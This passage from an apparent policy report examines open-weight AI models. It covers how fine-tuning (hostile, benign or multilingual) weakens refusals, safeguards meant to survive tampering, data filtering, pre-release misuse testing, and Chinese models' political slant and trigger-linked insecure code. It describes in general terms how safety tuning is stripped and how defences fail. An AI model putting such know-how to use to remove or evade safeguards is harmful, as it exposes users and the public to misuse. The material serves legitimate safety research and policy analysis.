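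Accidental loss of safety tuning does not make every customised model dangerous. In Qi's experiment with harmless data, Llama 2 still avoided the worst grade on more than 80% of the harmful instructions. But a model that usually declines such instructions is much less reassuring than one that almost always does for the many people who use a shop's chatbot without meaning to misuse it.

### Customising a model in another language

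Safety research relies heavily on English, while a company in Lisbon or Delhi will often fine-tune a model in its own language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects safety in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 1,000 harmless examples in English, checked these by hand, and used the same model to translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on one language at a time. They compared 357 models, including repeat runs and the unchanged originals.

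The tests used 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of each model's further training, and native speakers checked the translations. After this training, the smallest Gemma model often complied with about twice as many harmful requests as before. A larger Gemma model, after training in Portuguese, complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. This larger model generally became a little more cautious in English after training in other languages, so a developer who tested it only in English could have concluded that customisation had made it safer.

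A fourfold rise can start from a low base (for example, from 5% to 20%), and before training, models usually complied with harmful requests less often in other languages than in English. Compliance also did not always rise. After training, the smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests in every language except Chinese. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged it rather than made it safer. Changes in safety did not track changes in general ability, so a company cannot assume that a model that still does its job well will refuse harmful requests as often as before.

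Hawkins and colleagues studied only models of up to four billion parameters, and larger ones may hold up better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covered 12 European languages and found that safety tuning did not reliably carry over from English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behaviour after multilingual safety training, while smaller models struggled, especially in languages with less training text. This is a problem because people download small models most. A country whose language has few speakers may get the least protection from safety tuning, whichever superpower supplied the model.

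### R1 1776

DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan, or to give the Chinese government's position on them. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776. Perplexity wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", as eWeek reported.

According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than a thousand sensitive examples, in which people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive.

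Microsoft soon made a competing version of R1 and compared it with R1 and R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, covering subjects that R1 tended to block. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, report that R1 1776 answered 99.1% of the prompts and Microsoft's version 99.3%. Both answered about 2.2 times as many as R1, which implies that R1 answered around 45%. By this measure, the political retraining worked almost completely.

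Qi's results with harmless data suggest that the retraining could also have weakened R1's refusals on crime and violence. The best direct evidence comes from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), in which Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched systematically for subjects that models refuse. A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, still refused most of the criminal and violent topics they found, including weapons, human trafficking, fraud and threats.

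This is encouraging, but the method was coarse. The researchers generated six requests about each subject and counted the subject as refused if the model declined at least three. A model that went from declining all six to declining three would show no change. The published comparison also appears to use a compressed copy of R1 1776, which behaved differently from the full version.

Microsoft's test results are less favorable, though inconclusive. On 320 harmful requests, Microsoft's version of R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft had added 110,000 safety examples to its training, and Perplexity does not mention doing the same in its published account. When Microsoft asked for three cars that are easy to steal and how to steal them, its own version declined to give instructions, while R1 and R1 1776 both described general methods along with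 advice for owners. R1 was therefore already lax on this question before Perplexity fine-tuned it.

The test counts copyright violations as harmful, so the number of dangerous answers may not have halved even though the total did. Microsoft was also promoting its own model. The evidence suggests that R1 1776 kept most of R1's refusals, but that those refusals were not especially strong. Settling the question would require running both models at full precision on the same large set of dangerous requests and reporting the results by category.

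The retraining had side effects. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that R1 1776 did significantly worse than the original on mathematics problems in Chinese. Rager and colleagues found that the political refusals could come back when the model was compressed. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it needs less memory. The compressed version of R1 1776 refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the uncompressed version refused none. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the compressed model apologised and said it could not answer.

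Perplexity was running the compressed version in its own commercial service, so an American company was giving its customers Chinese political refusals after announcing that it had removed them. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The episode suggests that retraining had suppressed the earlier behaviour without erasing it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a thin mask over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it, which fits this episode. Anyone who replaces a model's norms should therefore test the exact version that users will get.

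### What a border changes

The weights are the same everywhere, so a student in Ohio can remove Kimi's refusals with the same hardware and for the same few hundred dollars as a student in Shenzhen. The user's location mainly affects whether the developer knows who has the model, hears when something goes wrong and can respond.

Developers know little about who downloads their models, even at home. Hugging Face lets publishers require registration or approval before anyone downloads the weights. But as *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out, people who upload a fine-tuned version, or even a direct copy, don't have to keep those conditions. The paper urges Hugging Face to carry them over, using automated checks to find similar models. This could work across borders, since developers from many countries publish there, but it would miss copies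 on other sites.

Suppose a bank in Nairobi builds a customer service bot from a Qwen model that a volunteer in Germany has compressed. The bank fine-tunes it in Swahili, and the bot begins helping callers commit fraud. Alibaba has no record of the conversations and may never hear about them. The bank might not know whether Alibaba's training, the volunteer's compression or its own fine-tuning is to blame. If the bank had rented a closed model, the developer could have found the conversations in its records and changed the model quickly. A bank in Hangzhou running its own copy would also lack that help, but it would share a language, a regulator and a court system with Alibaba.

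Alibaba could in principle sue a Kenyan bank that broke Qwen's licence, though a permissive licence may give it no grounds. It would have to find out that the bank was using Qwen, prove it, and then win in a Kenyan court or persuade one to enforce a Chinese judgment. Few companies would do this over a customer service bot. If a volunteer broke the licence and posted under a false name, Alibaba might not know whom to sue.

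Legal liability is likely to fall on the bank, because a Kenyan court can easily order a bank in Nairobi to compensate a customer but would have much more trouble collecting from a developer in Hangzhou. The bank therefore has a good reason to test its bot, while Alibaba has very little reason to spend money on making refusals survive fine-tuning in Swahili. Kenya's government still has power over local companies that use the model, though it has almost none over the developer.

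People who download a model may also get less protection than the developer's own customers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and reports that DeepSeek's separate risk control system raised it to "a superior standard". That system does not come with the weights, so a foreign bank that downloaded R1 to avoid sending customers' data to China would not get the added protection. The paper also warns that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections.

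A Chinese developer cannot stop an American company from removing its model's political refusals, just as Meta cannot stop a Chinese company from adding them to Llama. Third countries are equally free to adapt models but have less help testing the results. They may also dislike both the American and the Chinese rules. Microsoft warns in its documentation that its retrained R1 may give political answers that conflict with local law, and leaves compliance to whoever runs the model.

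### Whether a country exports its norms with its models

Supporters of open release sometimes argue that publishing models spreads a country's values. If this is true of safety norms, users abroad should notice a difference between, say, a Chinese model and an American one, and that difference should remain after they fine-tune the models.

There is fairly good evidence that anyone who uses a model unmodified receives its developer's choices, usually without knowing what they are, and that this gives the supplier some political influence. Rager and colleagues found that models from different developers refused similar requests about illegal activities but differed sharply on politics. Perplexity's customers ran into Chinese political refusals by accident.

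Users abroad also inherit a model's weak refusal norms. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 declined most openly malicious requests, which suggests that refusals depend heavily on phrasing. According to Webster, cited by The Next Web, China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A hospital in a third country that adopts a Chinese model may therefore get strict refusals on political subjects it never discusses and looser ones on hacking, even though hacking could harm it directly.

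The second part of the claim, that the norms survive fine-tuning, is much weaker. A hostile user can remove them for a few hundred dollars, and even ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics can weaken them. An importer can also strengthen the norms, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's version answered political questions that the original had blocked and refused harmful requests that the original had allowed. This took several hundred thousand training examples, so a small company is more likely to weaken the norms by accident than to strengthen them.

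The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 is the clearest case against the claim. It began as Meta's Llama, an American model that answered questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan. After DeepSeek trained it further to reason like R1, it refused those questions. Perplexity then retrained it to answer them again. Each company changed how the model handled political questions to suit itself, and Meta's original choices did not bind either of them. An American government that publishes models to spread its norms can expect to reach users who never change the settings, but it should not expect to constrain a foreign government or company that wants the model to behave differently and has the staff to retrain it.

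## Safeguards built to outlast fine-tuning, and tests made before release

Anyone can strip ordinary safety tuning from a model for a few hundred dollars, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that last longer. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives fine-tuning meant to remove it. No safeguard is permanent, because someone with enough data and computing power could teach almost any model almost anything. Researchers therefore measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard. They count training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of examples, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the attacker's training text.

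How resistant a safeguard must be depends on the attacker's alternatives. Raising the cost of removing it from $500 to $5,000 would deter few criminal gangs. But if removing it cost as much as training a comparable model from scratch, publishing the weights would hardly help an attacker.

Developers have tried training models so that their safeguards are harder to remove, and they have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

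### Making safeguards harder to remove

A prominent early attempt was *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Its method simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that those attacks would fail. The researchers then tried 26 attacks on the biology safeguards and 24 on the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards, most of them 500 steps long. Most of these attacks defeated older safeguards, but the new method did better, and the researchers concluded that the problem was tractable. They also warned that the protection was uneven, especially against attacks unlike those simulated in training.

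That warning proved justified. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later evaluations found the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Attackers could also consistently undo other existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer.

Claims that a safeguard will outlast fine-tuning tend to fail because a defender has to anticipate every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. If a safeguard stops 24 out of 26 attacks, someone with a private copy of the weights can try all 26 and find the two that work, without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

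Inconsistent testing has made progress hard to judge. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each research group chooses its own attacks and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attacks involving no further training could get past safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, because the dangerous knowledge was still in the model. Including one such attack in the safety training, as the paper proposes, made both that attack and fine-tuning less successful.

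As recently as August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* described the best safeguards as vulnerable within dozens of fine-tuning steps. It suggested that developers might do better by training against a wider range of attacks, or by building in safeguards before the model is finished.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Users cannot extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested how much this protects an open-weight model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

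To remove the text, software searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

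The researchers measured knowledge with a standard set of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, as intended.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled the safeguards used for comparison. Filtering could therefore protect a hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while customising it.

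The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Attacking a much larger model would cost more, but the experiment cannot show whether a group willing to spend $100,000 would also fail.

The filter offered no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such a passage, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then find it too and would need the model less. A second safeguard, added after training, stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

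The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. Its developer could leave dangerous biology out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that the model can use only when helping verified scientists. A developer that publishes weights cannot enforce this restriction, because users can give the model whatever documents they like.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would interfere with later learning. The training slowed the attacks slightly at best, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

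### Newer filtering methods

Removing whole documents from training data also removes useful text, since a textbook chapter may contain two dangerous sentences and forty useful pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. This gave a better balance between blocking unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones, and it worked better as models grew. The paper cautions that the trend might reverse in very large models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. It calls for tests on models above seven billion parameters, while the best open models have hundreds of billions or more.

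In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with the earlier suggestion of building in resistance while the model is still learning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents.

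Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical research an attacker needed before the filtered model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
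| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, the attacker needed about 20 times as much text against suppression as against document filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. General ability barely declined, although the model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

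Two million tokens is only about 15 novels' worth of text, or 0.01% of the largest model's training data. The advantage over token filtering also disappeared on medical exam questions when the attack lasted longer. DETER's results are promising, but they come from small models and do not yet justify publishing a large one that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens here, while O'Brien's filtered models withstood 305 million, but the two experiments used different models and subjects and measured different things. The target here was to predict the wording of medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model, which is much easier than answering hard questions correctly, the target in O'Brien's experiment. When a developer advertises resistance to a certain number of tokens, the figure means little unless the developer also says what the attacker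 was trying to achieve.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Biology filters mostly remove facts, but hacking is harder to filter out because much of it is programming, which customers want. Moonshot ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The Kimi blog describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which develops a model's skills after it has learned from a large body of text.

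*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of the model's hacking ability, which rose steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the tasks the model practised. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing a model better at hacking than any that already existed.

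Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the company's scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
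| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The additional training raised Kimi's score by 57 points, and filtering out the security material reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, or about a sixth. Fixing software requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it will handle strange input and testing it until it works. Attacking software requires much the same skills, so the released model had learned most of what it needed for hacking by learning to program.

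Filtering training data should work better against specialised knowledge than against skills that a model can develop through ordinary work. For example, people learned the facts about a particular virus from experiments, and a model cannot work them out by practising on other subjects.

The cut may also matter less to an attacker than one would expect from the scores. Suppose a gang finds two such flaws in a bank's systems and needs to exploit only one. If the attempts are independent, the unfiltered model would succeed about 99% of the time and the released model about 96%.

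Filtering from the beginning might remove more security knowledge than Moonshot's experiment did, because K3.1 Pro was built on K3 and presumably kept what K3 had learned. It might also weaken programming ability more. Moonshot's later filtering seems to have done little harm to programming, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. However, Maier gives no programming score for the unfiltered version, so the exact effect is unknown.

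An outside test confirms that the released model is still very good at hacking. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The finding seems to conflict with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, though Moonshot used a different test and may have had other closed models in mind.

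Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders can see from Moonshot's figures that its filter had only a small effect.

The figures are for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone tried to restore the missing skill. Z.ai used fine-tuning alone to more than double GLM's score for building attacks, so recovering ten points might be easy for a skilled group. To measure the filter's tamper resistance, Moonshot would have to fine-tune the released model for hacking and report how much training it took to get back to 90.5%.

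### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model by tuning it for misuse, and it kept the resulting weights private. Developers had usually reported only how often the released version of an open model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this a key flaw, because a determined attacker would change the model first.

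The company imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, giving it a web browser for the biology work. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger its safety policy tracks, because it judged the model nowhere near a dangerous level.

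OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, it also compared them with those of three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often by very little. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory know-how and was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding mistakes in procedures. Its clearest lead was on troubleshooting questions that experts wrote from their own unpublished laboratory work. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek.

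The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general faults such as managing time badly, misusing tools and stopping too early. This is consistent with Moonshot's experience a year later, when better general training produced a model much better at hacking.

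These results gave OpenAI two reasons to publish the weights. Even after tuning for misuse, gpt-oss performed worse than a model that the company did not consider highly dangerous. It also added little to what people could already do in biology with Chinese open models. This comparison mattered more to OpenAI than it had in earlier releases, because the company could do little to intervene once the weights were public. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to our decision", but do not present them as the only reason for it.

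Chinese releases made an American release easier to justify, and a Chinese laboratory could likewise use gpt-oss to justify its own next release.

The comparison's weaknesses don't all bias it in the same direction. OpenAI did not tune the Chinese models for misuse or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other problems could have made gpt-oss look too safe. OpenAI's specialised training sets were small and its tools fairly simple, and an attacker might get more from the model by training it on the biology documents the company had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

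The hacking comparison had a larger gap, because the only other model in it was o3, which is closed. The result supported the claim that gpt-oss was not highly dangerous, but it did not directly measure how much gpt-oss added to what existing open models could already do. Two new Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, also came out too late for the SecureBio tests. Even a careful comparison can therefore be out of date before the release it is meant to inform.

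OpenAI's filtering had less effect than O'Brien's. The company cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss, then found that the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the data on a subject is much weaker than trying to remove it all, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

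The test would be harder to pass with a stronger model. In July 2025 OpenAI had already begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. To publish a model at least that capable, it could no longer rely on the first reason and would have to depend mainly on the comparison with other open models. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, since many small additions can accumulate.

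### One careful developer among several

When less protected models are available, a deliberate attacker can simply use one of those. Moonshot's scores give a rough idea of how much its filtering achieved anyway. Suppose DeepSeek could also have taken 9.5 points off its model's score by filtering, which would have reduced it from 85.7% to 76.2%. An attacker who picks the highest-scoring of the two models would then have these options:

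| Who filters | Best score available |
|---|---|
| Neither company | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek only | 90.5% |
| Moonshot only | 85.7% |
| Both companies | 81.0% |

Filtering lowered the score of Moonshot's own model by 9.5 points, but the best score among available models fell by only 4.8 because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already public. If only DeepSeek had filtered, the best available score would not have fallen. If both companies had filtered, it would have fallen by the full 9.5 points. These results come from one company's internal test, and the South Korean breaches suggest that attackers also care about price.

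Other benefits don't depend on what competitors do. Removing a model's refusals, as volunteers have done thousands of times, does not give it knowledge it never had. A bank that fine-tunes a filtered model in Swahili will not accidentally restore that knowledge either. These users are not looking for a more dangerous model, so they would be safer with a filtered one even if a more dangerous one were easy to download.

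A developer can also make its safeguards easier for others to adopt. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, and Glarou and Jaggi published their code, so a laboratory in Beijing can use the methods as easily as one in California. O'Brien's filter also requires little computing, which should help. Competitors will be harder to persuade to adopt hacking filters, which offer modest protection and make models somewhat less useful to people finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

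Filters adopted now would not affect the copies of V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro that people already have. Filtering is therefore most valuable for abilities that no open model has yet. If no open model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the first developer to get close to that ability could keep it out of open models by thoroughly filtering out the relevant knowledge, but only until another developer published a comparable model without a filter.

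## Influence and dependence: what a country gains when others build on its models

Diffusion is the spread of a country's models into other people's products, research and public services. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Yet Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

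It isn't obvious what China gains when a company like Airbnb chooses a Chinese model. Some users may later pay for related services, or get used to Chinese models and technical conventions. The models' answers may spread the Chinese government's views. A company or government that can't easily replace a model may also have to accept its supplier's demands. A high download count is weak evidence for any of these gains, because people can use a model heavily without paying for it, agreeing with the political views in its answers, or needing the next version.

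### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. In April they had written to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and in July they added the food delivery company DoorDash. All three companies provided documents and briefings. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

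The report has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the frontier, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories.
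4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with state support, and its companies have begun to charge for some uses.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The company records support the first finding well. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. None of that money went to a Chinese developer, so a search for payments to China would have missed all of it. But the committees did not choose the three companies at random, so the records can show how businesses use Chinese models but not how many do. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the committees investigated Airbnb mainly because its chief executive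 had said it was "relying a lot" on Qwen.

The second finding may already be weaker. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open model came tenth, with six Chinese models ahead of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Eleven days after the report, Amazon released Ergo, which trails the best Chinese model by about three months. Companies may still prefer Qwen if it costs less to run.

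For the third finding, the committees relied partly on a September advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and says the Chinese government probably knew. At least one of its lists of supposedly copied models is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It includes GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so the claim doesn't fit R1, though it might fit later versions of V3.

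China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These statements are good evidence that some Chinese officials and scholars want other countries to depend on Chinese models, but not that publishing weights can create that dependence.

### Revenue and developer loyalty

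The developers of free models mainly hope to earn money from paid access and cloud computing. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. In July 2026, investors valued the company at about $65 billion, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue, so nearly all of that value depended on future growth.

That growth is uncertain, because a heavy user such as Airbnb may never become a customer. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is unclear whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open models will last, and say that government support is not guaranteed to continue. The House committees think leading developers are covering heavy losses with money from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders, and with subsidised computing.

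Price helps explain why developers adopt the models. In *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two scored the same on a general index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 $4.81.

A low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap, because a model may need more tokens or several attempts. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. But by April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of CAISI's seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

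The paper describes two feedback loops that adoption might create. In software, widespread use leads developers to improve and adapt a model, which attracts more users. In industry, cheap models make it easier to put AI into factories and robots, which produce data for training better models. Luong argues that American chip controls mainly affect training large models and would do little to slow the industrial loop.

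Alibaba probably benefits less from the software loop abroad than one might expect. Airbnb's conversations with its guests do not go to Alibaba, so they cannot help train the next Qwen. Alibaba can learn from the modified models, bug reports and techniques that users publish, but its competitors can learn from them too.

The industrial loop may be stronger, but its data comes mostly from Chinese factories. A Chinese carmaker would collect the same data from its production line even if no American company had ever downloaded Qwen. China could therefore gain a great deal from open models at home without gaining much from their use abroad.

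Luong also warns that American developers could lose the ability to set technical standards. DeepSeek helped popularise large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and so cost less to run. Other leading developers now use the same design, but they don't need DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek can't charge them or change the design they use. Setting a standard gives a company much more leverage when it owns a patent or controls a service that others need.

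DeepSeek's open models bring prestige to the company and to China. In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a growing source of soft power, the ability to influence others by attraction, and point out that the U.S. and Chinese governments' AI plans both call for developing them. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) worries that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Prestige is hard to measure, and it may not last long after another country's model takes the lead.

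### Slanted answers

A model can spread its developer's political views even if the developer never sees a conversation. In September 2025, CAISI checked models' answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such claims as American models did.

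The underlying rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated these claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The questions were about sensitive subjects, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

Language made an even bigger difference with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On a later version of CAISI's test, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found a similar pattern in moral judgements. DeepSeek's judgements differed most from those of Western models when researchers asked in Mandarin about situations involving institutions, such as corruption, though the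 paper calls this result exploratory.

How a company hosts a model may also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models. Answers from a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out. These results depend on the comparison group, since a Western model would stand out among Chinese models.

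Some of the slant is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 associated with Chinese government positions, then tested how they affected answers to 30 questions. If researchers can find such a pattern, users have a better chance of reducing it. Perplexity and Microsoft had already removed most of R1's political refusals by retraining, although some returned when Perplexity's version was compressed.

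These tests measured what the models wrote, not whether anybody changed their mind, so the claim that Chinese models are shifting foreign opinion is still an inference. Airbnb's guests mostly ask about bookings and refunds, so a slanted account of Tibet is unlikely to come up. The concern is more serious for a Taiwanese school that uses a Chinese model to teach history in Mandarin, because the tests found the most bias in that language and on that subject.

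### Insecure code and hidden triggers

The House report also cites evidence that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. In the best-known test, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions contained no sensitive words. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2% (The Hacker News, 2025).

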